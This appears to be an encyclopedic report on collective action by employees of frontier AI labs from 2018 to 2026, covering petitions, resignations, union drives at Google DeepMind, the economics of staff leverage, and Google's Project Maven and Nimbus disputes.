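# Collective action by frontier AI lab employees on safety and policy

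## What counts as collective action by AI lab employees

Since 2018, employees of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models have tried to change their employers' conduct by acting together. These companies, often called frontier AI labs, are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which owns the London-based laboratory Google DeepMind. Their staff have petitioned against military contracts, threatened to resign in large numbers, written to lawmakers, filed papers in lawsuits and asked trade unions to bargain for them. Most of the disputes have concerned what the companies build, whom they sell it to, who governs them and which laws should apply to them, and pay has rarely been the main grievance.

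Collective action here means two or more employees acting together, openly or in private, to change a decision that none of them could change alone. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) used a slightly narrower definition in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*. They found 25 such actions over AI in the United States between 2010 and 2020, in an archive of more than 300 across the technology industry. They counted an event if at least two employees, or people who had left within the past year, saw themselves as a group with a common cause. The cause had to matter to a public beyond the company and its investors. The group had to raise it with people outside the group, even if only other colleagues, and management must not have started the action.

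Most of this applies to the frontier labs, with two exceptions. The archive relies on English-language news reports, so it misses cases where a few researchers privately warn a chief executive that they will leave, unless a reporter hears of it. Much of the pressure may take that form at companies that depend on a few scarce specialists. The one-year limit also excludes people who left earlier and still act jointly on what they learned inside.

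US labour law also sets a minimum of two people for what it calls "concerted activity". *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes this as two or more workers doing almost anything that resembles labour activism. But the law protects only action over working conditions, so a dispute about a military customer may not be covered.

### Resignations, expert letters and lobbying

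A person who resigns in protest, or who takes evidence of wrongdoing to a regulator or a journalist, acts alone. David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 and criticised its approach to risk, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news report. His departure did not involve a joint demand.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic the month before began in the same way. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues still at the company then endorsed his public attack on its safety practices. Their endorsement only just brings the episode within the definition. They shared a complaint and took some risk by voicing it, but they did not jointly ask Anthropic for anything in particular.

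Sofia Liguori's case at Google DeepMind is harder to classify because she acted both alone and with others. She worked on electrical grids and, by her own account in the newsletter HR NEWS, wanted to object to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021, but did not know how. A colleague who was leaving on ethical grounds put her in touch with union organisers inside the lab. She stayed for another year and helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026. In April, the day after Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, she used sick leave and holiday to stop work in what she called a personal sick-out. She resigned in October. The demonstration was collective action, but the sick-out was not, since she did it alone. Her colleague's departure matters here because it led her to join the organising.

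Her own resignation may have had a similar effect. She published a term in DeepMind's employment contract that bars staff for life from criticising the company, and *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) credits her campaign with the company's move to amend it. Steinhorn's sources were Liguori and two anonymous union supporters, and the union drive was under way at the same time, so it is unclear how much her resignation contributed.

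Dismissals can also set off organising. In 2020, Google removed Timnit Gebru, a co-lead of its Ethical AI team, after she submitted a paper critical of large language models. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan record the protests that followed as the collective actions in this case.

Statements by outside experts differ from employee action because the signers can lend their reputation but cannot stop work on a model they do not build. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) groups academics, campaigners and company staff into one "AI community", which suits its study of how experts shape policy. It also includes a borderline case. In April 2018, 50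 researchers pledged to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology over a centre it ran with an arms company, and the institute soon clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons. These researchers could withhold their collaboration, but they were not employees and did not face an employee's risks.

A company's lobbying is the work of its management, even when staff contributed to it. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers there told Curi that they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation. The pressure inside OpenAI counts here as collective action, while the company's support for the bills was at most a result of it.

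Headlines can also mislead. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) is about guards at the companies' Californian offices who work for agencies such as Allied Universal and Securitas. Contract status alone would not exclude them, because Nedzhvetskaya and Tan count contractors who label data or otherwise contribute to AI systems. But the guards do no such work, and their strike vote concerned unfair labour practices.

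### When the chief executive signs too

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. It had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

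Given the names on the list, it is fair to ask whether this was staff action or the industry speaking through its staff. The signers' published comments carry a note that they speak in a personal capacity. OpenAI issued its own statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it believes the world may at some point need to pace AI development. The company and the employees therefore took formally separate positions, though they largely agreed.

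The statement fits the definition because no signer, including Amodei, could bring about an international agreement alone, and the decision lay with Washington. It cannot serve as evidence that staff changed their employers' positions, because a chief executive who signs has already agreed, and the signers made no threats against their companies.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard vocabulary for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to repair it through complaints and proposals, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people inside and complaining when they might have left. Belfield applied the idea of voice to AI staff. He opened with a remark by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that the best thing AI researchers can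 do is "vote with their feet", which is advice to exit.

In practice staff combine voice and exit. A threat of mass resignation uses the prospect of exit to strengthen voice, and it works only if the employer believes that people will go. Refusing a task lies between voice and exit. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh et al., 2022) describes how, in 2018, a group of Google engineers later known to colleagues as the Group of Nine refused, without resigning, to build a security feature that the company needed for defense contracts. A research strike, in which staff refuse work that would improve a company's main models, would apply the same tactic to a lab's central activity.

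The way the labs pay affects both the choice to leave and the choice to protest. Much of the compensation comes as shares or options, which usually vest, or pass to the employee in stages, over several years. A person who leaves early forfeits the rest. Belfield cites reports of AI specialists with little experience earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. By 2025, competition for the most sought-after researchers had pushed packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi, who also lists favourable vesting schedules among their perks. Leaving therefore costs the least for the people the companies most want to keep. Employees who hold equity also lose money if their protest reduces the company's value.

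### Whom the staff address

Most actions are directed at management first. In 2018 Google's staff petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied computer vision to drones, and then against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. That November, Belfield notes, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. Employees still use petitions. *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in November 2026 hundreds of Google workers asked the company to drop a plan to cut off Search for schools that turn off its Gemini AI tools.

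The board is a separate audience for employees where it can overrule or remove the chief executive, as OpenAI's could. The founders set OpenAI up in 2015 as a nonprofit so that no shareholder could demand a return. In 2019, to raise far more capital, they created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' gains, and left the nonprofit's board in control of it. The directors owed their duty to the mission, that advanced AI should benefit humanity, and the investors had no vote. The board could therefore dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 without the consent of Microsoft, the largest investor, and the staff who wanted him back had to press the directors themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a minority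 of the shares and the power to appoint the directors. Staff still write to the board. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, sent it a joint letter, according to Mediafax, about their dismissal and the danger that the models' written reasoning will become unreadable to human supervisors.

Some employees appeal to lawmakers and courts, which can compel a company to do what it won't do voluntarily. In 2024, current and former lab employees urged California's governor to sign the AI safety bill SB 1047. In 2025, former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief, a document from people who are not parties to the case, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union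 Recognition Talks* (2026). The company declined but offered talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November, the union and its partner Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British public body that settles such disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

Employees also address staff at rival companies, who cannot grant demands and can only make the same promise. Boag and colleagues write that after the 2016 US election, 2,843 tech workers, including employees of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, pledged to resist attempts to build databases that target people by religion or national origin. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees took a similar approach in "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter supporting the limits Anthropic had set on military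 use of its models.

The public hears about nearly all of this collective action, sometimes because the employees intend it. The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism over risk. According to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously. Publishing the letter also showed readers that some signatories were afraid to give their names.

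### How to judge a case

The first step in judging whether an action worked is to read the staff's demands as they wrote them. The Maven petitioners asked Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Google let the contract lapse and adopted principles against weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people. These were real concessions, but the principles promised much less than the petitioners had asked for.

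Another factor is what the decision-maker stood to lose by refusing employees' demands. Without the feature that the Group of Nine refused to build, Google would have trailed Amazon and Microsoft in bids for defense work. In April 2024, staff held sit-ins over Nimbus at two US offices. Google evidently thought it could do without the people it fired, who numbered about 28 that week and eventually near 50, according to the protesters' group.

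An employer can acknowledge a letter without conceding anything. Mother Jones reports that Google's leadership has acknowledged the petition about schools but has not answered any specific demand. Vote figures also depend on who voted. The 98% vote at DeepMind was among the union's own members, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that month that there had been no vote to unionise.

Even a clear concession may have causes other than employee pressure. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the company's evidence about its technology drives its policy positions, and others close to the labs pointed to political backlash and safety incidents. In 2018, Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon suspended the sales in 2020, after years of outside research and during mass protests over the murder of George Floyd. Boag and colleagues call the campaign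 successful, but Amazon's employees can claim only part of the credit.

A final question is whether the result lasted. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 but took on classified work for the Pentagon in 2026.

### Main episodes, 2018 to December 2026

| Date | Action | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google staff petition against Project Maven | Management |
| August 2018 | Google staff write against Project Dragonfly | Management |
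| November 2018 | Google walkout over sexual harassment | Management, public |
| December 2020 | Google staff protest at Timnit Gebru's removal | Management, public |
| November 2023 | Most OpenAI staff threaten to resign unless the directors do | Board |
| April 2024 | Google staff hold sit-ins against Project Nimbus | Management |
| June 2024 | Staff of three labs publish the "right to warn" letter | Management, public |
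| September 2024 | Current and former lab staff back SB 1047 | Lawmakers |
| April 2025 | Former OpenAI staff file an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit | Court |
| February 2026 | DeepMind staff demonstrate in London | Management, public |
| February 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff sign "We Will Not Be Divided" | Rival companies' staff, management |
| May 2026 | DeepMind union members seek recognition | Management |
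| July 2026 | Staff of rival labs publish *Pacing the Frontier* | US government |
| September 2026 | Anthropic staff endorse Jacob Coxon's criticisms | Public |
| October 2026 | Three dismissed OpenAI researchers write a joint letter | Board |
| November 2026 | Unions apply for a ballot at DeepMind | Central Arbitration Committee |
| November 2026 | Google staff petition over AI in schools | Management |
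| December 2026 | DeepMind staff in London await a union vote | Colleagues, management |

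## Why an AI company might give way to its staff

Hardly any of the employees in these disputes had the legal power to make their employer agree. When a company did concede, the usual explanation is leverage, meaning what the decision-maker would lose by refusing. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that staff at frontier labs have unusually strong leverage. Labour disputes are hardest for workers, he writes, where an employer can easily fire the organisers and hire substitutes. He argues that so few people can do frontier AI research that a company would negotiate with a dozen of the best even if the law did not require it. He values good researchers at tens of millions of dollars each and expects that firing a group of strikers would make national news.

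Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts more weight on reputation. He thinks public criticism of AI companies works partly because many people inside them want to do the right thing, and partly because managers fear that staff will decide the company is in the wrong, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. On this view, a newspaper investigation may be enough without staff threatening anything, because managers must also think about people who would leave quietly or never apply.

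The argument has four premises: few people can do the work, replacing them is expensive, they can move to a rival within days, and the company would lose more from their departure than from granting the demand. To compare the costs in the last premise, let *q* be the managers' estimate of the probability that the staff will leave, *L* the cost if they do, *D* the cost of granting the demand, and *R* the cost of the cheapest other remedy, such as a pay rise. Giving way is the company's cheapest course only if *D* is smaller than both *q* × *L* and *R*.

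Suppose twelve researchers, each worth $30 million to the company, threaten to leave, so *L* is $360 million. If managers think there is a one in four chance (*q*) that the researchers mean it, refusing has an expected cost of $90 million. The company would therefore drop a plan if its value (*R*) were $25 million, but it would keep a contract worth $1 billion. Alexander mainly argues that *L* is large, while most of the objections concern *q* and *R*.

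### How scarce the researchers are

Pay is the best available evidence that these staff are scarce. In 2025, a very small number of people received packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Sam Altman claimed that year that Meta had offered some of his best staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to the French news report *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026). The figure should be treated with some caution because Altman was describing a competitor's offers.

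Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) sets out its personnel costs. The company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 people in three months, or roughly $322,000 each. That figure overstates what a typical employee takes home, because nearly two-thirds of it was stock and the rest included benefits and payroll taxes as well as salaries. Even so, personnel took only about 15% of revenue over the first nine months of the year, so Anthropic can afford to pay a great deal to keep its staff. Its spending shows how much it values them, but it could also easily offer them a pay rise instead of a concession.

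Whether the labs could replace staff who left depends on what work those staff did. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That is a net gain of more than 200 people a month, or Alexander's dozen about every two days. But many of the recruits work outside AI research and engineering. When Fortune (2026) counted more than 500 open roles at Anthropic in August, about 90 were in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering.

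Scarcity has protected ordinary technology workers much less. JS Tan, who co-wrote the archive study of AI protests, told Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* that employers at first conceded to protesters but later began to retaliate against them. When interest rates rose after the pandemic, the companies also laid off large numbers of workers. Elon Musk dismissed 80% of Twitter's workforce. A petition with thousands of names will include many of these less protected workers, and its force may depend on how many scarce researchers sign it.

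Noam Shazeer's career gives a rough idea of how much it can cost a company to refuse a researcher. Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. He founded a start-up, Character.AI. Google later paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back as a co-leader of its Gemini models, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), a Chinese news analysis. The payment also covered a licence to the start-up's technology. Shazeer left again less than two years later.

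### How quickly they can leave

Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was going to OpenAI. In the same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic a month earlier.

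The best-known researchers can therefore easily find an offer from a rival. California law makes it easier to accept one because it voids most clauses that bar employees from joining a competitor. English courts will enforce such a clause if they find it reasonable, so DeepMind's London staff may have to wait longer to move than colleagues in San Francisco. However, three famous moves are not enough to establish the rate of attrition across a company, and they do not show that staff forced a change of policy. 钛媒体 attributes the Google departures to a poor fit between the company's advertising business and its AI ambitions.

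Protesting employees also need a better employer to move to. Garrison Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026) lists Google, OpenAI and SpaceX among the companies that agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI for "any lawful use" in classified work. A Google engineer who objected to those terms would gain little by moving to OpenAI. Anthropic had refused similar terms, so employees at the other labs could more believably threaten to leave.

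### Whether losing them costs more than the demand

Curi reports two signs that executives make this calculation. An investor in OpenAI told her that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep the best researchers. And Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. The timing suggests the criticism mattered, although executives also faced a wider political backlash.

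Anthropic named the possible loss of key staff among the risks for investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies that plan to sell shares commonly disclose a long list of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026).

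Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). If staff stopped work, customers' use of existing models would keep many of the machines busy, but Anthropic would still be paying for the capacity it had meant to use for research, and its rivals would be catching up.

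How much a demand would harm the company matters just as much. Lovely thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a contract with the Pentagon, but he does not expect them to stop the companies from building systems that can replace human labour. Zvi's reading of Anthropic's filing supports this view. He takes the use of AI to improve AI to be the core of the business plan, and he notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Slowing that work would harm the company far more than cancelling a donation, and no plausible number of resignations would outweigh that harm unless competitors slowed too.

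Managers may also keep people by raising their pay instead of meeting their demands. In 2017, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google because they were worried about what it might do with their technology. Lovely writes that Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. Their threat to leave was credible, but they got more money instead of the independence they wanted.

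Alexander adds a reason to concede that involves no threat of loss. He argues that executives often cannot make believable promises because nobody inside the company can enforce them. If organised staff would investigate a broken promise and complain about it, regulators and customers could have more reason to trust the company's word. A management that sincerely wants to keep a commitment might therefore welcome the pressure. Nobody has yet tested this at a frontier lab, and the argument does not help staff whose managers would rather not be bound by their commitments.

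### The free-rider problem

Staff with leverage still have to act together. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a shared interest often fail to pursue it. If Google drops a military contract, every employee who wanted that outcome gets it, but only those who campaigned have put their careers at risk. Each employee therefore does best by leaving the campaign to others, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody campaigns.

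Signing is worthwhile for an employee if *p* × *B* + *s* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the amount by which her signature raises the chance of success, *B* is the value of success to her, *s* is any benefit from the act of signing, and *c* is the expected cost. Suppose success is worth $50,000 to her, *s* is zero, and signing carries an expected cost of $5,000 from lost promotions and the risk of dismissal. Her signature must then raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. That might be possible if she is one of twelve researchers who are hard to replace, but not if she is one of 600 signatories.

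Olson concluded that small groups organise more easily than large ones, and that large groups usually need compulsion or some private reward for members. Alexander's dozen researchers fit the first conclusion well. The second makes large petitions puzzling, since they offer no reward except a clear conscience or the respect of colleagues. That is evidently enough for many signers, especially when signing takes little effort and carries little risk, but it is less likely to be enough to make people resign or strike. Safety demands face a further difficulty because most of the benefit of a safer AI system goes to people who have never worked for the company, and an employee who thinks only of her own gain will take very little of it into account.

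### Why one person can stop a petition

People also look at what their colleagues do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 9 will wait until nine others have joined.

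Suppose ten employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The employee with threshold 0 signs first. The employee with threshold 1 sees that name and signs, which makes two names, enough for the employee with threshold 2. The process continues until all ten have signed.

If the employee with threshold 1 instead had threshold 2, and the other thresholds stayed the same, the petition would end with one signature. The first employee would still sign, but the next two would each be waiting to see two names, so nobody else would sign. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, so the two groups are almost equally willing to protest. But an employer who judged discontent by the number of signatures would conclude that everyone in the first group was unhappy and only one person in the second was.

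This suggests that organisers should worry most about the first few names. If the lone signer persuades one of the two hesitant colleagues to launch the petition jointly, it opens with two signatures. The other hesitant colleague joins, then the person with threshold 3, and eventually all ten. Real employees, though, care who has signed as well as how many, and a respected senior researcher's signature may influence them as much as those of several ordinary colleagues.

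Anonymous signing can lower thresholds by reducing the risk to each signer. If it lowered every threshold above zero in the second group by one, the chain would again reach everyone. Colleagues must still be able to see how many people have signed, so organisers can check each signer's employment privately and publish a running total. The two DeepMind union supporters who spoke to Steinhorn stayed anonymous and cited as one inspiration a Serbian student movement that avoided having a visible leader.

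Secrecy weakens the pressure on the employer, however. Managers cannot tell whether an anonymous list includes the people they could not replace. Secret research strikes raise the same problem. According to Guardian reporting quoted by Lovely, DeepMind staff have considered withholding important improvements to Gemini while continuing minor updates, so that managers would not notice. Such a strike would be safer for those taking part, but colleagues could not tell how many had joined, and managers who did not know about it would have no reason to concede.

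With a conditional pledge, nobody has to act first. Each employee promises to sign, or to resign, only if a stated number of others make the same promise. A trusted person holds the list until then, so nobody is exposed if too few people join. In the second group, a pledge that takes effect at three names would succeed, because the employee with threshold 0 would join anyway and the two with threshold 2 would each have the two companions they wanted. Once the three names became public, the other seven would follow in turn.

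The pledge also reduces free-riding, because when a campaign is one name short, the next person to sign decides whether it happens. Choosing the number is difficult. In the second group, a pledge set at two would fail, since only one person would join with just one other. A pledge set at ten would give any one employee a veto. The list is also a risk, because a leak before the pledge takes effect would give managers the names of people who had counted on secrecy.

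### Equity, departures and thin petitions

Employees who hold stock or options have a financial stake in the company they want to change. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, IBTimes UK reports. Holders could already exercise options accounting for about half of that value, and the rest had yet to vest. Limits on selling also delay when employees can cash out. Eligible employees may sell up to 10% of the covered shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its annual results. A strike in the months around the listing would put a great deal of the strikers' own money at risk.

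Wealth may later have the opposite effect, because someone who has sold enough shares can afford to resign on principle. By April 2026 investors had bought about $4.66 billion of stock from selected shareholders, including current and former employees. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei has worried that large rewards could make it harder to keep people who care about the mission. It also describes Anthropic's interviewers asking candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted that he would not be happy, though his anonymous account is unverified.

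Anthropic will also give its employees a formal say. Under the plan in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), staff other than the co-founders will receive shares that carry votes on certain limited matters but have no financial value. The co-founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on ordinary questions. Zvi reads the arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust that elects most of the board. If so, the employees' votes matter most when the founders already agree with them.

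The people most willing to protest are also among the most likely to leave. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* (2026) names four people who left between Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic and David Robinson's from OpenAI: Joe Benton of Anthropic, and Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of DeepMind. In Granovetter's terms, departures like these can remove the employees with thresholds of 0 and 1, and those who remain may then wait for one another indefinitely. The dismissal of the three OpenAI safety researchers changed the makeup of the staff in the same way, and it showed that OpenAI would accept the loss of at least a few specialists. A departure can still prompt others to act, as Coxon's did. But HR NEWS reports that Sofia Liguori, after resigning from DeepMind, told Democracy Now! that she and her colleagues should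 have gone on strike.

Managers can also see from a published petition how many people did not sign. According to Lovely, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to keep the company's AI out of classified work, and Google made the Pentagon deal anyway. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so fewer than one in a hundred signed. Under the threshold model, many others may have agreed with them. But managers need to know only how many will act, and a low count lowers their estimate of *q*.

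Small groups of employees have sometimes won minor concessions. Meta employees petitioned against an internal data-collection programme known as MCI, and an organiser told Tech Policy Press that the next step was to grow from hundreds of supporters to thousands. Meta meanwhile agreed to let employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time, which required little of the company and left the programme in place.

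### What happens when AI does the research

Alexander urges staff to act soon because automated research could begin to make them obsolete in 2027. In May 2026, Lovely also thought their power was near its peak, though he expected full automation to take longer than some were predicting. If full automation comes, a company will be able to buy chips to do the work of its highest-paid staff, and *L* will fall to almost nothing.

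The labs report rapid progress in automating their own work. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

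These numbers measure tasks, but a company that lost its researchers would also need judgement about which tasks are worth doing. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, describes an outside test in which agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

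Hiring is another reason to doubt a sudden change. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic had more than 600 open roles in November, and cited base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers. A company that expected to manage without researchers within a year would have less reason to compete for them at such salaries, although it might still pay for a year's lead over its rivals.

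Partial automation could even give some employees more leverage for a time. If agents do the engineering while people choose the questions and check the answers, each remaining researcher directs more work, and losing one does the company more harm. Engineers whose tasks the agents take over would lose leverage first. Short strikes would also become less effective, since managers could keep agents working on well-defined tasks for several days.

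Alexander thinks automation would make a popular first cause for a staff organisation, because it threatens the jobs of researchers who have no particular worry about AI safety. These researchers would have a direct interest in joining, but they would need to do so while the company still depended on them.

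## Petitions over military work at Google, 2018 to 2026

Petitioning their own management is the easiest way for employees to apply pressure. Signing does not stop any work, but managers learn how many people object and who they are. If somebody leaks the text, customers, recruits and politicians also learn of the dispute. Google is a good test of the method because its staff made similar demands over military work several times between 2018 and 2026, and won something substantial only once.

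### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google joined later that year. Google's software picked out objects such as trucks in the footage so that analysts could find them faster, according to *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018).

Most employees did not know about the work until someone described it on an internal mailing list. About a week later, on 6 March, *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made it public. Google replied that the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons.

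Objectors answered Greene in an open letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces in full. They argued that she had ruled out only a narrow set of uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it for those purposes anyway. They demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too, but the signers said this made the work no less risky for Google.

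More than 3,100 people had signed when The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* in April. The total eventually came close to 4,000, according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*, or nearly one in twenty of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company. About a dozen employees resigned in May. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number at "dozens", but the lower figure comes from Gizmodo, whose reporters spoke to some of those who left. Academics also published a letter supporting the staff, among them Asaro, a philosopher who had long campaigned against autonomous weapons.

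On 1 June, Greene told a weekly meeting of cloud staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one ended in 2019. Three attendees told reporters that she explained the decision by saying the backlash had been bad for the company and that Google had pursued the contract at a time when it was actively seeking military work (Engadget, *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract*, 2018).

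Executives rarely tell their own staff that a protest changed a decision, so her statement is good evidence that the backlash mattered. But "backlash" covers hostile press coverage and the academics' letter as well as the petition. Pichai told a Wired conference that October that Google was not run by referendum, and that the debate among AI researchers had also influenced him. The staff started the controversy, since outsiders would have had little to react to without their leaks, but nobody can say how far the petition alone would have moved Pichai.

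The concession cost Google little in the short run. Greene had told employees the contract was worth $9 million, but emails that Gizmodo obtained showed that Google's sales staff hoped revenue would rise from $15 million to $250 million a year.

### The AI Principles

On 7 June 2018, Google published seven principles for its work on AI and listed four kinds of application it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help injure them, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". The company said it would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

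The ban on weapons was so narrow that it might have allowed Maven itself, because the main purpose of software that finds trucks in video is to interpret images, however officers use the results. Google also said that it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. By that standard, a general-purpose model would be easier to defend than the "customized" surveillance engine the Maven petitioners had described, even if the customer were the same. Google sold roughly that kind of general-purpose model to the Pentagon in 2026.

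The staff may also deserve less credit for the principles than for the end of the contract. According to an Associated Press report, which CBS News ran as *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Google had been working on such policies piecemeal for years. The protest probably sped them up and made it hard for Google to avoid listing forbidden uses.

Google enforced its AI principles itself. In March 2019 it appointed an outside council to advise on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her record on transgender rights and immigration. Google then cancelled the council about a week after appointing it, which removed the only outside body that might have complained when Google later weakened the principles.

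For a while the principles seemed to restrain the company. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist who later left over military work, credits the principles for the withdrawal. Google said at the time that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, and that it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it may have been unlikely to win anyway.

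Maven continued without Google, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with long ties to US intelligence agencies, took over much of the work. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* describes how Maven became a core military system. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion. The petitioners asked only that Google stay out of the business of war, so Maven's growth does not mean they failed, but employees who hoped to slow the military's adoption of AI achieved very little.

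### Project Nimbus and the firings

In October 2021, about 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees published a letter asking their companies to withdraw from Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. They left out their names because they feared retaliation. Neither company withdrew.

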